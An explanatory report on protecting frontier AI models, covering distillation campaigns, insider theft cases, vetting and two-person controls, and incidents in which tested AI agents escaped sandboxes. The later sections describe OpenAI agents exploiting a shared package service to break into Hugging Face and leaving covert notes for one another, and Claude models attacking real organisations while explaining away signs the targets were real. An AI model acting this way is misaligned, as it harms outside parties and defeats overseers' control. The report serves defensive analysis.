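A rival may not need the weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The service is meant to send out these answers, so this isn't a side channel. The new model has different weights and usually falls short of the original, but it can acquire many of the same abilities for much less money. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

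The defences that protect the file don't prevent this. A check that recalculates each reply would find nothing wrong, because the replies are genuine. An egress limit would have little effect. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, 150 million answers come to 600 gigabytes, as much as a service producing 100 billion tokens a day sends out in a day and a half.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The same month, OpenAI told a US House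 committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
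| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the totals include more than answers collected for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

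The forwarding also exposed the requests of Moonshot's customers to Anthropic. These included working passwords from several large Chinese companies and surveillance footage uploaded by a user Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The customers thought they were using a Chinese service and had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving their data.

The US government made similar accusations on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

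### The replies, and how much to believe

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's AI progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide and accused the United States of a double standard. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li add that the advisory gave no evidence for its security claims.

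The point about double standards is partly fair, and Fortune (2026) was already asking in February where standard industry practice begins. But the American complaint is mainly about fake accounts, stolen payment details and broken terms of service. Developers don't need any of these to use the Chinese models that anyone can download, so the two practices are not quite the same.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, because only Anthropic has the logs. The company also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with the firms it accuses and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The government's advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that. The dates may be a careless mistake, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer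 details.

It still seems likely that large-scale collection took place, because two competing companies and three agencies describe it. How much it contributed to the Chinese models is much harder to determine. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes a large effect plausible. But a company also needs chips, a capable starting model and skilled staff to use the answers, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the final result.

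Anthropic also warns that a distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, but can pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects.

### Making the answers less useful

Defences against distillation look more like fraud prevention than containment. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks requests that seem designed to extract training data and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. Claude now also gives customers only a summary of its reasoning, because the full text is especially valuable for training another model. Shorter answers also use up less of an egress limit. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, though this could harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

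In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. This is a large improvement if it lasts, but the range is wide, and Anthropic can't count extraction it fails to detect. A 90% cut, if applied to the number of exchanges, would reduce a campaign of Alibaba's size to about 15 million, close to the total that Anthropic called "industrial-scale" in February.

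Distillers can also switch to another model when safeguards block them. Zhipu first tried to distill the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those to be less protected.

The surest defence is to keep a model away from the public. As of September, Anthropic had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues likewise treats a model's answers as something to protect, because a rival could use them for distillation.

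## How much depends on the people who have access?

The people who build and run a model still have access to it when the public does not. Staff must be able to enter an air-gapped room, and a limit on outgoing data has to let out the results that researchers need. An insider can therefore bypass barriers that might delay an outsider for years.

Insiders do harm for different reasons. A malicious insider takes secrets on purpose, perhaps for money or a cause. A coerced insider acts under threat, for instance to relatives abroad. A careless insider means no harm, like the member of Japan's army who brought in an infected USB drive against the rules. Over-trusted insiders have more access than their jobs require, or colleagues who have stopped questioning them. This is the employer's mistake, and it increases the damage that any of the others can do.

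### Nineteen months at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Wire China describes him as a mid-level engineer, but his job gave him access to confidential information about Google's hardware, its software and the AI models that ran on them.

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files, and the department raised that figure to more than 1,000 in February 2025. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founding another. According to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors that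 he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google had guards and badge readers, restricted the most sensitive files to staff who needed them for their work, logged file transfers, and used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity. It still noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files. Ding told an investigator that the files were only a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them.

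Google learned later that month that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Its staff then searched the records of his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while he was in China, which made him appear to be at work. The colleague may have thought of this as a small favour.

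A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

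On 1 September, a court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

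An egress limit would not have helped here. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages. At roughly 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 megabytes of text, which a connection capped at 1 megabit per second could send in under a minute. Drawings would make the files larger, but they would still be tiny compared with a model.

### Seventeen days at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. PPC Land reported that Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and, according to xAI, had access to components across all of its technology.

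xAI alleges that Li copied trade secrets onto his own devices on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at its rival OpenAI. The company says it found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. That is 17 days, far quicker than at Google, but two weeks after Li had resigned. xAI had also just helped Li sell about $7 million of its shares because it wanted to keep him, so generous pay was evidently no guarantee of loyalty, at least on the company's account.

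xAI also alleges that Li admitted the theft. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the court found enough evidence to restrain Li temporarily. An order of this kind preserves the situation while a case proceeds and doesn't decide who is right.

Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that OpenAI's engineers knew of any disclosure (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets (Konduparty, 2026).

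### Inside classified networks

Two well-known leakers worked inside government systems that used background investigations and networks kept apart from the public internet. Private companies might still do better if they could copy these measures.

Edward Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii with a top-secret clearance and the broad technical access of a systems administrator. According to a 2016 House Intelligence Committee report, he began mass downloading in the summer of 2012 and took about 1.5 million documents, though the number he passed on is not publicly known. The public learned of the leak in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the documents and Snowden identified himself as their source. He says he acted to expose unlawful surveillance. The United States has charged him with espionage offences, but he lives in Russia and has never stood trial.

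Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, looked after computer networks at a base on Cape Cod and had a top-secret clearance for the work. From 2022 he shared classified material with an online chat group, apparently to impress its members. The leak went on for more than a year, until the documents spread to larger sites and journalists noticed them in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received 15 years in prison. An Air Force investigation found that some of his superiors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had failed to report it properly.

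| Insider | Access held | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | 19 months | New uploads, then news of a conference appearance |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Components across all of xAI's technology | 17 days | A routine review of logs |
| Snowden, NSA contractor | Top-secret files, as a systems administrator | Roughly a year | Newspaper stories based on the files |
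| Teixeira, Air National Guard | Top-secret intelligence, as a network technician | More than a year | Documents spreading online |

Vetting didn't stop Snowden or Teixeira, and neither did the separation of their networks from the internet. Vetting still has some value. Millions of Americans hold security clearances and very few of them leak, though nobody can say how many would have done so without the checks. But both men had access to far more than their own tasks required, because the people who keep computers running, including those at AI companies, can often reach the files on them.

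### Weights that authorised people passed on

Neither of the two best-known leaks of model weights required a break-in. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Because Meta had chosen to share the weights, a better-guarded data centre would not have prevented the leak.

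In January 2024 an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar model online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and carried a watermark.

Both leaks are relevant to models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Once a customer has the weights, the developer depends on the customer's staff, whom it hasn't vetted and can't watch. The leaks provide little evidence about how well a company could guard weights that it never shares.

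### Fewer people, and two at a time

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning thief in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one thief among *n* people is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which comes to 63% for 1,000 people but only 5% for 50. The real rate is unknown, and it surely depends on how much a thief could gain. Still, cutting the number of people reduces the risk whatever the rate is, and it doesn't require the company to guess who is dishonest.

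Requiring two people to approve an action reduces the risk further. On the same assumptions, the chance that a group contains at least two thieves is about 0.1% for 50 people and 26% for 1,000, so two-person approval works much better when few people can give it.

These figures are too optimistic because people don't act independently. One thief can recruit another, or ask a friend to approve something without looking closely. The colleague who allegedly scanned Ding's badge shows how this might happen without a plot. The US government standard that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating the people who approve requests, which makes it harder for two of them to maintain an arrangement.

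In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues want two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, at least one of them from a small group of weight custodians. They suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. Only custodians would be allowed into the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Interlocking doors at every entrance are meant to stop anyone from following a colleague in or using a borrowed badge.

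The ban on interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the weights also protects against insiders. An engineer who can type any command on such a machine needs only a moment alone with it to steal the weights. If other people must test and sign every program before it runs, a would-be thief has to show them the code.

Thiergart and colleagues sort all positions into five sensitivity levels by what the holder can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US security clearance form. Staff at the third level must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth must give notice of travel. At the top two levels, the company interviews the employee and people who know them. Custodians also accept restrictions after they leave. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

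Repeated checks seem more valuable than one good check at the start. Ding had been at Google for three years before the first upload that prosecutors described, so even a perfect investigation in 2019 might have found nothing. A later one might have turned up the company he founded in 2023, since he was presenting it to investors. But rules about second jobs depend heavily on employees being honest. Google's employment agreement restricted outside work, and Ding didn't mention his.

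The draft's monitoring measures range from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close observation of how custodians use protected systems. A team from security, legal and human resources would assess warning signs and could suspend someone's access. Google had the records and Teixeira's superiors had the warnings, so the hard part is probably getting someone to act. A misbehaving AI model with access to the same systems is also a kind of insider, but background interviews would not help with that threat.

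### Why know-how is harder to confine than a file

A company's research methods are even harder to guard than the designs and software in Ding's case. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new way to train a model, improve it after training or run it faster.

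Insights into how to train models are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a year earlier with about a third of the computing power. A thief can apply a stolen training method to every later model, whereas stolen weights give immediate use of a single model. Applying the method still requires chips, data and skilled engineers, so it is much less useful to a criminal gang than to a rival laboratory.

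How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from a model's behaviour. Weights are easier to protect in most of these respects because they are one enormous file that few people need to handle directly. A training method may be spread across laptops, slides and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the shortest. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

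Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, six more than RAND counted for model weights. Their experts judged it highly feasible, even for amateurs, to spy through people or exploit weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures. In this scheme, an employee who says too much at a conference is a serious risk, even if they mean no harm. The ratings came from only 20 experts, who gave yes-or-no answers that RAND converted to a five-point scale, so small differences between the scores mean little. The general conclusion is hard to dispute, because firewalls can't monitor what employees say in person.

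RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing a project so that few people know all of it. At the lower levels, this is ordinary need-to-know practice. Against capable states, it could require separate facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

Some know-how will leave anyway, because people change jobs. In dismissing xAI's suit, Judge Lin wrote that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they ask about a candidate's past work, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Engineers aren't allowed to take the files, but nobody can make them forget how a project went. Containing research secrets in the same way as weights would require restrictions that the law doesn't provide and that most researchers wouldn't accept.

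### Objections to watching the staff

Close monitoring intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. The government standard behind the SL5 draft recommends using personnel records to spot trouble early, such as a pattern of conflicts with colleagues, but it also says that this could raise significant privacy concerns and that lawyers should be involved. Thiergart and colleagues address the problem in part by applying more scrutiny to people with more access, so that most employees would face little more than routine checks. This is reasonable if the group with access to the weights is small and its members know what they are agreeing to. It works less well for protecting research know-how, because a large part of the company may need it.

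Employment law also limits what a company can demand. California, home to most of the leading American AI companies, voids nearly all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so the draft's restrictions on former custodians could not include such a ban there. US law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which intelligence agencies use in vetting. Monitoring rules differ between countries, and the draft leaves the differences to a separate document.

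Suspicion may also fall unfairly on foreign-born staff, particularly those from China. Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022, after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias.

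Defenders of stricter vetting reply that foreign governments do pressure people through their relatives, and that ignoring this would leave those employees less protected. That is true, but it is a better reason to offer them help and a safe way to report threats than to exclude them. Snowden and Teixeira were both born in the United States, so a company that looked mainly at nationality would have missed them. Rules about conduct, such as unexplained copying or an undisclosed second job, would have applied to Ding regardless of where he came from. Even neutral rules have uneven effects, though, since a duty to report foreign contacts is a constant burden for anyone with family abroad but a formality for some other employees.

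Researchers also complain that secrecy slows them down. People who can't discuss their work with the next team will repeat its mistakes, and some may leave for a laboratory with fewer rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree, and expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply when companies protect insights than when they protect weights. They answer that the first two of their five security levels have few drawbacks, and that a company could probably adopt the third, which adds protection against insiders and organised criminals, without changing beyond recognition. They also leave each company to decide which insights to protect. Some stay valuable for only weeks before somebody else discovers them, so it would be foolish to reorganise a company to protect those.

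### Can a private company vet well enough?

Thiergart and colleagues say their five levels are the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that the levels are strong enough. A company can't lawfully look up an applicant in intelligence files, so it may have no way to discover that a foreign intelligence service has already recruited the person. They therefore suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers, and they ask readers with relevant experience for evidence.

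Government help with vetting would probably catch some planted or compromised employees whom a company would miss. It would also give the state a say in whom a private laboratory may employ, which makes the objections about privacy and unfair suspicion more serious. Snowden and Teixeira held government clearances, so even a company with full access to official vetting would still need the other measures. Thiergart and colleagues rely on two-person approval partly because it can still work when vetting has failed.

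## What happened when AI models were tested in supposedly isolated environments?

Vetting staff doesn't stop an AI model that finds its own way out of a test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into several organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had meant to keep these tests off the internet, but neither had air-gapped them.

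### A sandbox with an exit

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see what the models could do, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this kind of work. In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" but said in the same sentence that the models could install software through an internal service that fetched it from public sources.

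When a language model works as an agent, only the commands it writes run in a sandbox, while the model itself runs on separate machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions, such as editing a presentation.

Agents that write code need ready-made software packages. OpenAI ran a shared internal service to download these packages, rather than letting each sandbox download them directly from the internet. This was a sensible precaution that reduced direct contact with the outside. But it also connected each sandbox to a machine that was itself connected to the internet, and the models got out through this service by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

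The service also connected the sandboxes to each other. OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, but agents in separate runs used the service to leave notes for one another. OpenAI thinks this let the agents achieve far more than any one of them could have alone.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough while the sandboxes could still reach shared services, private network links and other systems with their own connections. To check whether a computer is isolated, an engineer therefore has to find out what each machine it connects to can reach. An air-gapped network would have had neither direct nor indirect routes to the internet.

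### Who noticed, and when

The research model had used the shared service in unintended ways during its training, well before the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI reconstructed most of these dates afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Agents in training runs begin to misuse the shared service and leave notes on it |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team observes some of this activity |
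| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that somebody has taken control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 to 8 July | Tests resume on a rebuilt service, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
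| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The internal team saw forbidden internet access more than seven weeks before the 19 July alert. OpenAI admits that it should have responded faster to some early signs. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't realise that agents were passing notes, so they treated the outage as a problem with one piece of software, repaired it and restarted the tests.

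Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intruder on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that left more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

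OpenAI now has software that reads its models' written reasoning during such tests. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, but OpenAI improved the software specifically to catch the behaviour seen in this incident, so it may do less well against an escape that looks different.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had said a day before disclosing the Hugging Face break-in that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

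### A connection left open

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected in total. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Another company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

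Claude didn't have to break out of its test environment to reach real systems. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

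The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection until the July review. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A wrong setting can go unnoticed for months if it rarely causes visible harm, and six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500.

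In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, it put more of the blame on the models because they had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

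The company still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' behaviour determined how they used it. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, also agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff.

Meta had a similar problem when a model it was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to a news article of 10 August reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In a separate case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but no barrier had failed, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had given the model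 internet access on purpose.

### Did a model cross an air gap or steal its own weights?

None of these incidents involved an air gap. OpenAI's sandboxes had a connection to a service that could reach the internet, and Anthropic's test machines could reach it directly. The incidents are strong evidence that capable models can get through a flawed sandbox or exploit a wrong setting, but they provide no direct evidence about whether a model could escape a room with no connection at all. That would require something like the covert channels Guri's group studied, or help from a person.

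Nobody has reported a theft of model weights either, although OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI reports that they took credentials, four private code repositories and limited data from Hugging Face, as well as credentials from OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the first three incidents and that the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. It says the models in all four incidents never pursued anything except the exercise.

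An agent that leaves its sandbox can send commands to new places, but the model's weights stay on the machines that run it. To steal them, the agent would have to break into those machines too and then get a very large file past any limit on outgoing data. OpenAI's agents did break into other internal systems, so separating the sandbox from the weights is useful only if the company defends that separation as carefully as its boundary with the internet. After the incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and said it would tighten access to weights more generally.

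### Calls for a true air gap

Some security practitioners concluded that sandboxes were no longer good enough. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," said Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity business (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl agreed that developers should consider an air gap. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology said the industry needed a safe place for such tests, which his company's test centre offers. All three work for businesses that sell security products or services, so they stand to gain from stricter requirements.

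Sidhu's reasoning is still sound. A sandbox connected to a service is only as safe as that service's software, and OpenAI's models found flaws in one such service that its developer hadn't known about. If models keep getting better at finding flaws, a company can't rely on having fixed them all first, but it can remove the connection.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a more conservative view. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he argues that the OpenAI incident was more about containment than about the attacker, and that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. Anthropic's incidents fit this view well, since somebody could have found the open connection by checking before the tests began. OpenAI's case fits less well because it involved unknown flaws, but limiting what a shared service can reach is also a long-established precaution.

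An air gap is also hard to use in the kind of test that went wrong at Anthropic. The sandbox has to exchange messages with the machines that run the model, so a complete air gap would have to enclose both. If an outside company runs the test, the developer must either bring the tester's environment into its own isolated facility or hand over a copy of the model's weights. Handing over the weights would make an escape less likely but theft easier. Bringing the environment inside avoids that added risk of theft but makes it harder for the tester to work independently.

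### What the companies changed

On 20 July OpenAI cut off all outgoing network access from the sandboxes in its research environment, and it later removed the shared software service from that environment. By late August its rules barred high-risk work from any "direct or transitive" (through another system) internet access. Two separate layers of network controls now enforce this, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so breaching one layer shouldn't be enough to get out.

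Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and admitted that it had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its only layer of defence. It said on 31 August that, by default, a test environment may now connect only to the interface of the model under test, and that testers must verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test starts, they must also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision. Software monitors each run and is supposed to block an attempted escape before the command takes effect.

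Anthropic also now wants testers to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. If a wrong setting gives the model internet access, the instruction still applies. The old wording would be false, and would give the model a reason to think that everything it finds online is part of the exercise.

These are considerable improvements to sandboxes, but even Anthropic's strictest default keeps one connection open. Its safety depends on that connection carrying only messages to and from the model.

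The changes slowed OpenAI's research. In July it had already accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for safer environments. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

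Isolation accounts for only part of this delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also judged that its unreleased model Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level of risk. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the cost of disconnecting its test environments, so outsiders cannot tell whether full isolation would be affordable.

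According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the US Congress cited the breach when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, though they had drafted the bill before the breach became public.

### Why not disconnect everything?

Many of the tasks that companies want to train and test models on require resources from outside the isolated environment. An agent, like a human programmer, would get much less done if it couldn't download software, and some tasks involve searching the web. OpenAI says it tried to balance security against usefulness, and allowed browsing or software downloads where the work needed them. Anthropic expects that some cybersecurity tests will still require the internet, and it wants a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

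A model may behave differently when it thinks a test isn't real. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about how they would behave on the real internet. A perfectly sealed test is safer, but it may be a worse guide to how a model will behave after release.

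Disconnecting a sandbox without changing the tasks can also cause problems. In one of the earliest signs at OpenAI, on 8 May, an agent with no internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using files that were available only online. The task was impossible, and the agent spent a long time looking for a way out. ExploitGym had a similar problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes during the Hugging Face incident. Isolation seems to work better when everything a task needs is already inside the sandbox, and Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution.

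A company can meet many of these needs by copying material into the environment in advance, including the software packages its agents use and a large collection of web pages. The copies become outdated, however, and someone has to bring in new ones and check them for hostile content. Thiergart and colleagues face the same difficulty with training data in their SL5 draft. A stored copy also can't replace a live service that responds to what an agent does.

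### A stored copy of the web

Despite OpenAI's August controls, another research model gained limited internet access in September, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would no longer give frontier models live internet access during training. The models now use a stored version of the web, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). The new policy is stricter than the August rules, which had still allowed some research jobs to fetch live pages case by case.

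A cached copy of the web is safer only if agents can't use it to send anything out. In May, agents in an unrelated training run used an earlier web cache at OpenAI to create files on Hugging Face's site. Whether the new version is better depends on what it lets through.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI had its own strongest models attack the new environment, and they found holes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be separate. Discovering such holes in a deliberate test is much better for a company than learning of them from a victim's blog post. Since the models found network paths to the internet, the environment that OpenAI calls "offline" apparently still had some connection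 to the outside when the tests began.

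## Can a kill switch stop an AI system?

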